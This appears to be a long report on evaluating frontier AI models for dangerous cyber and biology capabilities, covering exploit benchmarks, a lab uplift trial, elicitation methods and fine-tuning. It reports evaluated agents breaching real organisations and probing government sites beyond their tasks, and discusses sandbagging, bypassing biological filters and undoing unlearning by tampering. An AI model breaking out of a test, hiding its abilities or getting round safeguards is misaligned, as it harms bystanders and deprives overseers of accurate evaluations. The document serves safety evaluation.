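| Limit per attempt | Two hours | 300 turns, each a round of thinking and one action |
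| Result | Working exploit or not | Furthest point reached |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 working exploits | Full takeover on 18 of 41 |

The tiers show partial progress that pass-or-fail scoring would have hidden. On ExploitBench, the eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes. Only GPT-5.5 gained control of what the program did next, and only on one flaw. When it ran in OpenAI's own coding software instead of the benchmark's plain scaffold, it completed the takeover on that flaw.

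The two benchmarks also show how much a score depends on the set-up. Mythos Preview exploited 38 of the 185 V8 flaws (21%) in ExploitGym with the defences off, but took over V8 in 44% of cases in ExploitBench with the defences on. The defences are very unlikely to have raised its success rate. The benchmarks also differed in their sets of flaws, their limits and the information they gave the model, and the published totals can't separate these effects. When Wang and colleagues switched on the defences within ExploitGym and changed nothing else, the success rate fell substantially but not to zero.

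Both benchmarks start from a known flaw, so neither tests whether a model can find an unknown one. They correspond to an attacker who studies a published fix and targets people who have not installed it yet. This threat is real but narrower than the one OpenAI's Critical threshold describes.

Such benchmarks can also go out of date within months. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a score of 100% on ExploitBench for GPT-6 Astra. A benchmark can't measure further improvement once a model has a perfect score, so researchers move to other targets. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), for instance, tests for five intermediate capabilities in the Linux and Windows kernels.

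### Keeping a realistic test contained

Testing a model in a sealed network may lower its score, because the model can't look things up, download tools or choose among millions of targets as a real attacker can. Connecting the network to the internet makes the test more realistic but puts at risk people who never agreed to take part.

In 2026, models under test reached such people. About 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents were involved in the July break-in at Hugging Face that CSIS described, according to METR's independent investigation of August 2026. METR found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. Nobody had asked them to attack an outside company. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude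 models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

The companies first responded by stopping some of the work. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After a further incident in September, OpenAI paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had added safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). OpenAI was again giving outside evaluators access to a new model by 26 October, when SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra.

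Evaluators who want both realism and containment can copy parts of the outside world into the sealed network, including websites, software libraries and bystanders' computers. This is expensive, and the copy leaves out whatever its builders didn't think of. Before testing whether a model can escape, evaluators also have to plan for the possibility that it might break into their own systems. The stronger the model, the less they can rely on last year's isolation to contain it.

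The incidents show that models sometimes get past the defences of a working organisation, which an undefended range could not test. They don't give a success rate, because nobody planned them as experiments or counted failed attempts.

### Experts probing by hand

Some dangerous abilities can't be tested against an answer key. An evaluator checking whether a model will suggest a new kind of biological threat can't write down the correct response in advance, and wouldn't want to publish it. Evaluators can instead use expert-led probing, in which a specialist talks to the model, follows up on anything worrying and judges the answers.

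OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to test a helpful-only version of GPT-6.2 Astra in a secure setting. The experts acted as adversaries without specialist knowledge who were just starting to look for ideas, and tested whether short, open-ended prompts could draw out sensitive information about existing or new threats. They judged that the model was weak at this and struggled to combine known biological concepts into creative or novel scenarios. This account comes from the system card, OpenAI's report on the model's tests and safeguards, as reproduced in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026).

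An expert can notice problems that grading against an answer key would miss, such as a plausible but wrong answer or a vague remark that points to something dangerous. Alongside SecureBio's fixed tests, its virologists question models by hand to assess what they know and how willing they are to answer high-risk questions.

But outsiders can hardly check the results of probing. Two other experts might have asked different questions, and OpenAI withheld the specific findings because publishing them could itself create a risk. The experts also followed instructions to imitate an adversary who doesn't know what to ask, so their result is weak evidence of what a determined specialist could get from the same model. To test for that, an evaluator would have to let the experts use everything they know.

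Probing can at least be quick. The same system card includes an exploratory test by Sequitur Research in which the model runs weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms, designing the experiment, operating the instruments and recovering from mistakes. This resembles a real project much more than a conversation does, but OpenAI does not yet have a threshold for a concerning result.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

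Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise use, so measuring it requires human participants. In a randomised controlled trial, evaluators randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, so that the two groups differ in little else.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a biology laboratory. The non-profit Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They all had four hours of training in how to use language models and were then randomly assigned to two groups. One group, of 76, could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic,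 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

The organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. Participants had to find a method, then pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Before the trial, the team registered its main measure, the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. Staff mixed the samples from both groups before assessing them, so the assessors couldn't tell who had used a model.

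Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) finished the core sequence. The difference was not statistically significant.

Too few people finished for this result to show that the models made no difference. If three more people in the model group had succeeded, that group would have been ahead, seven to five. The team had designed the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. At the completion rate it saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

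Hong and colleagues therefore looked for an effect in the rest of the data. They pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Access could therefore have moderately reduced the success rate or more than doubled it. The team also chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the registered measure.

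The difference between the groups was clearer in partial progress. Participants with models got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In the cell task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they took about six days less. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the overall pattern a positive trend, which seems fair. Given these results, a very large effect of those models on those novices is unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible.

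The set-up was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and split the work into separate tasks. But participants could not study the tasks outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, whereas a criminal could do both.

### Why the models helped so little

The models in the trial were already very good at biology questions, and researchers disagree about why this didn't carry over to lab work. The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and can't easily put into words. Some of the trial's findings fit this explanation. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone work may teach sterile technique better than text does.

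Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that lack of laboratory experience is weak protection, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. The cell task gives this view some support, because more than half of the internet group completed it, although the trial's planners had expected it to be hard without a mentor.

An alternative explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for the DNA task. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right pieces of DNA, but only 12 of them assembled the pieces correctly, which suggested that most had failed at the manual work. However, many had also requested wrong pieces and then used those in the laboratory.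 Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the manual part was 41%, about twice what the original count implied.

Choosing the pieces is a problem a computer can solve, so better models should get it right. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. The 41% may be too high for novices in general, since people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, this reanalysis weakens the case for treating manual skill as a lasting barrier. An evaluator who records only the final result can't tell whether an experiment failed because the model gave a wrong answer or because the person had poor manual skills.

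### Trials and release dates

By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, developers had replaced the models used in the trial. Participants started in June 2025 with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 arrived in August, two weeks before the trial ended. By April 2026 AISI was testing Mythos Preview. This problem is hard to avoid with a trial that takes months, because a company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release, according to METR's post.

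The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to the post by one of its organisers. The post's estimates for two biology question sets are in the same range, at $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. A question set is cheaper to reuse, but models tend to beat the experts on a new one within months, and it then becomes much less useful for ruling out risk.

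The organiser's solution is to run trials about twice a year and use them to calibrate the quick tests that companies run on every model. This works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release if a trial finds a problem, so it doesn't work for a model that people have already downloaded.

A regular series would also make each result easier to interpret. Before seeing the trial's results, experts and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12% for the internet group and 27% for the model group, so even the baseline surprised them. Some later lowered their estimates of the risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a fivefold uplift in a future repeat would be associated with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Such judgements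 are rough, but they indicate in advance how much a given result would matter.

Evidence about newer models comes mainly from computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with an expert baseline. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, compared this result with the laboratory trial and concluded that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Its evidence on physical work still came from that trial, which used mid-2025 models.

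The review also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A trial that recruits only novices could therefore miss the people who gain most. METR's post also calls for trials with experts, but describes them as likely to be much harder to run, because teams of specialists are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define.

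Trials with people measure both what the model can do and how well participants use it. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph may be the easiest way to show the model what has gone wrong with an experiment. In Zhang's study, models working alone often did better than the novices using them. A trial may therefore be a fair guide to what untrained people can do with a model now, but underestimate what they will do once they learn to use it or someone builds better tools around it.

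## Bringing out full performance without training: refusals, tools, attempts and computing time

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, SecureBio tested two versions of it on getting past the checks that companies run on synthetic DNA orders. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the version intended for release refused outright, while the helpful-only version scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested before.

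Poor prompts, missing tools, too few attempts and too little computing time can hide a model's ability, just as refusals can. Each leaves traces in the transcript, the record of what the model wrote and did during a run.

| Cause of the low score | What the transcript shows | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | A filter blocks the request, or the model declines, changes the subject or answers only in part | Has the filter turned off and uses a helpful-only model |
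| A poor prompt | The model solves the wrong problem, or gives a right answer in a form the grader can't read | Rewrites the prompt |
| Missing or faulty tools | The same error message keeps returning, or the model loses track of what it has tried | Repairs the tool or adds a better one |
| Too few attempts | The model makes different mistakes each time, or succeeds once among many failures | Repeats every task and reports a success rate for each |
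| Too little computing time | The run stops at its limit while the model is still making progress | Raises the limit until the success rate levels off |

Large evaluations produce too many transcripts for people to read. Anthropic describes using a language model to check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts for refusals or sandbagging, in a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6* by the blogger thezvi.

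### Refusals and refusal correction

A filter outside the model may block a request, or the model itself may refuse it. SecureBio records the two separately. The distinction matters because a developer can switch a filter off, but needs a different version of the model to remove refusals learned in training.

Scoring every refusal as zero treats unwillingness as inability. Refusal correction instead leaves out the refused questions and scores the model on the rest. If a model refuses a fraction *r* of the questions and answers a fraction *a* of the others correctly, its raw score is (1 − *r*)*a* and its corrected score is *a*. If it attempted every question, its score could be anywhere from (1 − *r*)*a*, if it got all the refused questions wrong, to (1 − *r*)*a* + *r*, if it got them all right. For a model that refuses 35% of a test and gets 70% of the rest right, that range is 45.5% to 80.5%.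 If it refuses 90% instead, the range is 7% to 97%, so the corrected score is little evidence of how well it could do on the whole test.

The correction is accurate only if the refused questions are about as hard for the model as the others. They may well be harder, because models tend to refuse the most dangerous questions, which can need the most specialised knowledge. Suppose half of a test's questions are sensitive, and a model would get 80% of the ordinary questions and 40% of the sensitive ones right if it attempted them all. Its true score is 60%, but if it refuses all the sensitive questions, its corrected score is 80%.

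This bias can change a ranking. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model scored 64.7% on questions about especially dangerous human pathogens and refused almost none of them. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 had higher corrected scores, but GPT-5.4 had refused 35% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 more than 90%. Their higher scores may reflect greater knowledge or a tendency to refuse the harder questions. Comparing the three models only on questions they all answered would help, although few would remain.

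A model can state a refusal and still help. In a protein-design test, GPT-5.5 often declined, suggested a safer-sounding alternative and then gave an answer that met the original request. On one task it made a refusal statement in every run but still scored points. SecureBio's correction excludes all such runs, so it discards successes along with failures. Evaluators should report the refusal rate and the scores with and without the correction, and read some of the refused answers.

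A helpful-only model avoids most of these problems because it attempts nearly everything. It also suits tests for misuse, since even attackers with few resources can currently get around refusals. For that reason, the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to keep a low-refusal version for testing. The test version should otherwise match the release version closely, or its score may not apply to the model people will use.

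### The assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

Evaluators learn more when they can test several versions of a model side by side. SecureBio did this with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, starting on 26 October 2026, three weeks before the public release. The versions had the same underlying model but different safeguards. They behaved very differently on one of the tests, which was again about DNA screening.

| Version | Requests refused | What the result is evidence of |
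|---|---|---|
| Full production safeguards (three configurations) | 100% | What an ordinary user can get |
| Biological filters off, early version | 2.1% | What a user can get after bypassing the filters |
| Biological filters off, updated version | 100% | The same, after OpenAI's correction |
| Helpful-only | 0% | What the underlying model can do |

The helpful-only version scored 69.8% on this test, slightly below the helpful-only GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. The model was therefore quite capable of a task that the production versions always refused.

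On the virology troubleshooting test, the safeguards made little difference to accuracy. After correction for refusals, the early version with filters off scored about 61%, and the four versions that SecureBio plotted all scored between about 59% and 62%.

The most important finding was the early GPT-6.2 Astra's refusal rate of 2.1%. Earlier pre-release models had refused every request on the DNA-screening test, even without filters. Astra almost never refused them, so the filters were nearly the only protection. SecureBio points out that a jailbreak could bypass the filters, or a developer could switch them off for trusted customers. In some cases the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but the same help might work on a dangerous sequence.

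SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated configurations on 6 November, and the new version without filters refused every request. An evaluator who tested only the production versions would have seen 100% refusals throughout and missed the weakness. Testing the helpful-only version would not have revealed it either, because that version is supposed to comply.

Other evaluators disagreed about the model's progress in biology. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi notes that Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found some gains and some losses. He suspects sandbagging, but the evaluators also used different tasks, which could by itself explain the disagreement.

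### Prompts and tools

When a model tries and fails, the tester has to work out whether an attacker would get stuck at the same point. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three causes of failure: faults that are easy to fix, such as a badly worded prompt, limits that only some attackers could overcome, and real limits of the model. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology but sometimes made indentation errors when it submitted a program. This fault is easy to fix because a simple format check would catch it. Very uneven results on similar tasks also suggest a problem with the test.

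Testers should make these repairs on practice tasks and then run the test on tasks they haven't used. Otherwise, a prompt rewritten after several failures may contain hints about the answers.

Better tools help more on some tests than on others. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 68% on a set of highly specialised biology questions, both with and without OpenAI's Codex coding software. Tools have few uses in answering written questions. On an exploit benchmark, however, switching from a plain scaffold to OpenAI's software enabled GPT-5.5 to complete an attack.

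Comparisons between models can be unfair if testers have put more work into one than another. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI says its cyber tests may slightly underestimate models that anyone can download, because it did not tune the set-up for them. Sometimes testers know that their elicitation is poor but have nothing better. According to thezvi, this happened when Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could time harmful actions well, and it undermined Anthropic's confidence in the result.

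Set-up errors can also make a test too easy. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted route for an attack, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. However, a configuration error had given the model more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, but no login details. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that the model therefore started from "a position of assumed compromise". The result is strong evidence of what the model can do from partly inside a network, but not of whether it can break in from outside.

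### Repeated attempts

A model that rarely succeeds on a single attempt can still be likely to succeed at least once over many attempts. If it succeeds 5% of the time, the probability of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, or about 40% over 10 attempts and 92% over 50. A model that looks unreliable in a test could therefore be very useful to an attacker who can keep trying.

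A report should say which of these figures it gives. Irregular gives GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on long attack scenarios, but for short challenges it says that the model solved 20 of 22 at least once. That figure alone doesn't show whether the model solved a given challenge nearly every time or only once in many tries.

The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. In one set of jailbreak tests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts the model as successful only if it never gives unsafe help across *n* attacks. A model that resists 99% of independent attacks would withstand 100 in a row only about 37% of the time.

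Attempts are often not independent. If a model always solves one of a test's 20 tasks and never solves the other 19, its average success rate is 5%. After 50 attempts at each task, it will still have solved only 5% of them, not the 92% calculated from the formula. Whenever success rates differ between tasks, using the average rate in the formula overstates the share of tasks that the model will solve after repeated attempts. Testers can avoid this error by repeating each task and calculating a separate success rate for each one.

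Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. A person who studies each failure and changes the approach may be more likely to succeed on the next attempt. A test that restarts the model from the same prompt every time would miss this improvement.

The number of attempts an evaluation should count depends on the threat. A criminal looking for a flaw in a downloaded program can run the model thousands of times in private and check automatically whether an exploit works. In a laboratory, each attempt may take weeks and use up materials. The attacker also has to recognise a success, so fifty written plans that include one good one are of limited use to a novice who can't tell which it is.

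On a live network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each failure has a 20% chance of being detected, which ends the attack. An attacker who keeps trying until detected eventually succeeds with probability *P*, where *P* = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8 × *P*, or about 21%. Retries in AISI's undefended simulated networks take time and money but carry no risk of detection, so the results are a better guide to attacks on unmonitored networks than on monitored ones.

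### Computing time

Evaluators usually limit how long a model can work on a task, for example by capping the number of turns, the cost or the number of tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes). Until late 2025 these limits often made little difference, because models got stuck early and mostly wasted any extra time.

That changed for cyber tasks with models released from November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments that allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at the testing company Irregular. AISI gave the models a tool that condensed their earlier work so they could keep track of a long run. Recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

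AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. If the rise were steady, that would be about 5.4 points per doubling, and the next 5.4 would require another 50 million tokens. A larger token budget alone could therefore take the model across a capability threshold.

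AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, but repeating them is expensive. At the average price, 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $10,000. A limit that is generous for one test can also be too low for another. On Zero Energy, the median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so a $60 limit would have turned at least half of each model's successes into failures.

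Irregular suggests choosing a budget by calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In an invented example, a $2 limit per run and a 2% success rate give a cost of $100 per success. A $10 limit and a 30% success rate give $33, while a $20 limit and a 35% success rate give $57. As the limit increases, the cost per success first falls because more runs succeed, then rises because the extra money goes to runs that have already gone wrong.

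AISI presents the lowest point on this curve as a way to estimate capability without overspending. That budget is sensible for imitating a criminal who wants cheap attacks on many targets. But an attacker who needs one success against a valuable target would pay $57 instead of $33. For that threat, the evaluator should keep raising the limit until the success rate stops improving, or report that it was still rising when the budget ran out.

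These findings come from cyber tasks, and AISI could not fully separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model. AISI also cites METR results suggesting that the gains may not continue at high budgets for all software engineering tasks. A tester in another field would need to measure how performance changes with budget in that field.

### Safety margins

Even a well-funded test is limited to the techniques available at the time. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI calls any one-time elicitation a lower bound on the abilities that may emerge in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation methods keep improving. AISI likewise stressed that the Zero Energy results show the models' minimum capabilities.

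Some developers therefore add a safety margin, acting while a score is still some distance below the level they consider dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends building margins into thresholds because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving room for better elicitation techniques, treating results as valid for a limited time, or both. If a model is only a small advance, developers may be able to estimate this margin from the score gains that better elicitation produced in earlier models.

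Suppose the dangerous level is a 20% success rate, each doubling of the token budget adds five percentage points, and the developer expects attackers to be able to use four times the tested budget before the next assessment. Two doublings would add ten points, so the developer should act at a measured score of 10%. If the score came from a small number of attempts, it would be less certain and the developer would need a larger margin.

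A margin of this kind covers improvements the developer can foresee. It would not have covered chain-of-thought prompting, which changed what GPT-3 could do long after its release. A larger margin gives more protection but also restricts more models that would never have become dangerous. If a developer has published the weights, the margin has to last as long as people use the model.

Developers may also have stronger versions of a model that they haven't tested. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by a former OpenAI researcher, argues that companies underestimate risk by not evaluating versions trained specifically for a dangerous task. In a discussion of the post, the researcher agrees that better scaffolds will make models more capable after release, but adds that companies sometimes already have specialised versions internally and do not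 seem to test those either.

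## Fine-tuning: training a model to show what it can do

An evaluator who has already tried better prompts, more tools and longer runs can train the model on tasks like those in the test. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as the most widely used way to recover an ability a model is hiding.

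Evaluators fine-tune a model for two reasons, which call for different tests. First, the model may be underperforming because it refuses, imitates the way people work or sandbags, and a little training may fix that. Second, the threat model may include an attacker who has the weights, because the developer published them or somebody stole them. Such an attacker can train the model too, so OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) recommends that tests of a downloadable model include fine-tuning.

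| | Undoing underperformance | Imitating an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What can the model already do? | What could somebody turn the model into? |
| Amount of training | As little as brings the ability out | As much as the attacker could afford |
| If training teaches a new ability | The score overstates what the model could do before | The new ability is part of the risk |
| Main way to go wrong | The model underperforms only on tasks unlike the training tasks | The attacker has better data or methods than the evaluator |

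### The procedure

The evaluator collects tasks that resemble the dangerous one and splits them into three groups. The evaluator trains the model on the first group and tests it on the second, because a model tested on its training tasks could score higher just by memorising the answers. The third group helps the evaluator decide when to stop training, because too much training on a few examples can make a model worse.

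In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from demonstrations, which are tasks with good answers attached. For a task *x* and an answer made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training reduces the loss

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁).

The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each token of the demonstrated answer. The model therefore learns to write what the demonstrator wrote, even if it could have done better.

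In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a person or program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Greenblatt and colleagues used a simple version called expert iteration. In each of 50 rounds, the model attempted 640 problems and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 solutions. Evaluators don't need to know how to solve the task, but they must be able to recognise a solution. The model must also succeed occasionally, because otherwise there is nothing to reward.

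Either kind of training can leave most of the model unchanged. A popular shortcut called LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, LoRA might add the product of two thin tables, 4,000 by 8 and 8 by 4,000. It then trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million, or 0.4% as many.

The evaluator then runs the trained model on the unseen tasks, still with good prompts and tools, because fine-tuning does not show how much a better scaffold would add. A test of general ability is also worth running to check that the training hasn't damaged the model.

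### Revealed or taught

If fine-tuning raises a model's score from 20% to 60%, the model may have had the ability all along, or the training may have taught it. One clue is the amount of training, since four examples could get a model to stop refusing but could hardly teach it virology. Another is whether the model also improves on subjects missing from the training data. An evaluator can also give the same training to a weaker model known to lack the ability. If the weaker model improves just as much, the training probably taught something.

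Keeping the training tasks different from the test reduces the risk of teaching the answer. Redwood Research gives the example of testing whether a model can evade safety tests by behaving differently when it sees the year 2024. Training on this behaviour directly could probably teach it even to GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so success after such training would mean little. But the more the training tasks differ from the test, the more easily a model could perform well in training and still sandbag in the test.

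When the aim is to imitate an attacker, the amount of training needed to produce the ability matters, regardless of whether the model had it before fine-tuning. This is because many more people can collect a hundred training examples than can pay for a million dollars of computing time.

### Evidence from password-locked models

If fine-tuning raises a password-locked model's performance to a level no higher than it reaches with the password, the gain could come from revealing an ability the model already had. Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code, then fine-tuned the models in several ways.

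On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a whole program. Training on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, and training on one subject often unlocked subjects that the researchers had locked with a different password. But fine-tuning was not very effective when the training problems came from an area where the model had never been locked.

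Fine-tuning often recovered less of the hidden ability when the demonstrations were poor. When the examples came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than Llama-7B but often well below its own performance with the password, and more examples did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this limitation weakened Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. On the code-explanation task, even high-quality demonstrations did not fully recover the hidden skill, probably because it came from reinforcement learning and was better than what the model could learn by imitating them.

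Reinforcement learning recovered most of the performance on programming and code explanation, but only if the locked model was already good enough. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated one that could hardly solve the problems. A model locked to produce random text did not recover. This is unsurprising, because a model that solves one problem in 10,000 has only about a 6% chance of at least one success in a round of 640 attempts.

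In a small-scale experiment, models that had learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had learned it in fine-tuning, although the researchers did eventually unlock them. A model that sandbags for its own reasons might be even harder to unlock, since its behaviour could depend on more complicated features of the context than the presence of a password.

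*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and with steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs. It tested both ordinary password-locked models and "circuit-broken" ones, whose extra training disrupts their activations so that the hidden ability is harder to reach. Prompting recovered hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but steering did not. Only fine-tuning worked on the hardest task, writing code, so Hofstätter and colleagues recommended it. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, have since overturned the result on steering for multiple-choice questions, but they still regard fine-tuning as the most reliable method that changes the weights.

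### Undoing unlearning

A developer may try to remove a dangerous ability through unlearning, which trains a model to do badly on one subject while keeping its other knowledge. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether the knowledge was gone. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta with eight billion parameters, to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. They then tried eleven ways of getting it back. Five changed only the prompt, two changed the activations and four changed the weights.

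The table shows the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology that the original model and four of the unlearned ones answered correctly. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Unlearning method | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack on weights or activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
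| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who used only prompts would have concluded that the model with Representation Rerouting knew almost nothing about the subject. Tamper Attack Resistance held up best, but this is not very reassuring because its model had become so bad at ordinary conversation.

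All the fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. The examples were biology papers, so the model could have learned a little from them, but such a fast recovery suggests that it still had most of the knowledge before the fine-tuning.

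Che and colleagues also propose fine-tuning as a test for models whose weights stay private. Evaluators can't try every prompt that users might invent, but fine-tuning is likely to be a stronger test than any prompt. On 64 of the 65 models tested, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. It also recovered at least as much as a secret prompt attack developed by AISI on 60 of the 65.

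These figures are less reliable than they look because the 65 models are far from 65 independent tests. All of them derived from the same Llama model, and 64 were snapshots from eight training runs, with one run per method and eight snapshots per run. The exceptions also show that fine-tuning doesn't set a strict upper limit. Even on the original model, prompting did slightly better than tampering.

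The case for testing a model by tampering with it is stronger when its weights will be published, because attackers can then tamper with it too. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published accounts of its safety tests for Llama 2 and Llama 3 do not mention this kind of attack. *TamperBench* (2026) now collects many of these attacks in one test suite, which measures how harmful a model's answers become and how much general ability it keeps. The second measure matters because an attack that removes the refusals but leaves the model incoherent would be of little use.

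### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI ran a much larger test before it published the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, to see whether an attacker could bring it up to OpenAI's "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat.

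The imagined attacker had technical skill, good training software, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for an H100, the chip OpenAI used, $1 million would buy 500,000 hours, about a quarter of the 2.1 million hours used to train gpt-oss-120b.

Wallace and colleagues first trained the model with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. This brought its refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% and did not lower its scores on general benchmarks.

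For biology, the researchers continued the reinforcement learning and gave the model a web browser, because earlier work had shown that browsing raises scores on these tests. They took the training tasks from public and internal sets of biology and chemistry questions. They also created exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, because in early experiments the model was furthest behind human experts at this.

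Scores on many of the biology tests rose substantially, partly because the trained model no longer refused to answer. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the trained model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The trained model was worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols, even after the extra exercises.

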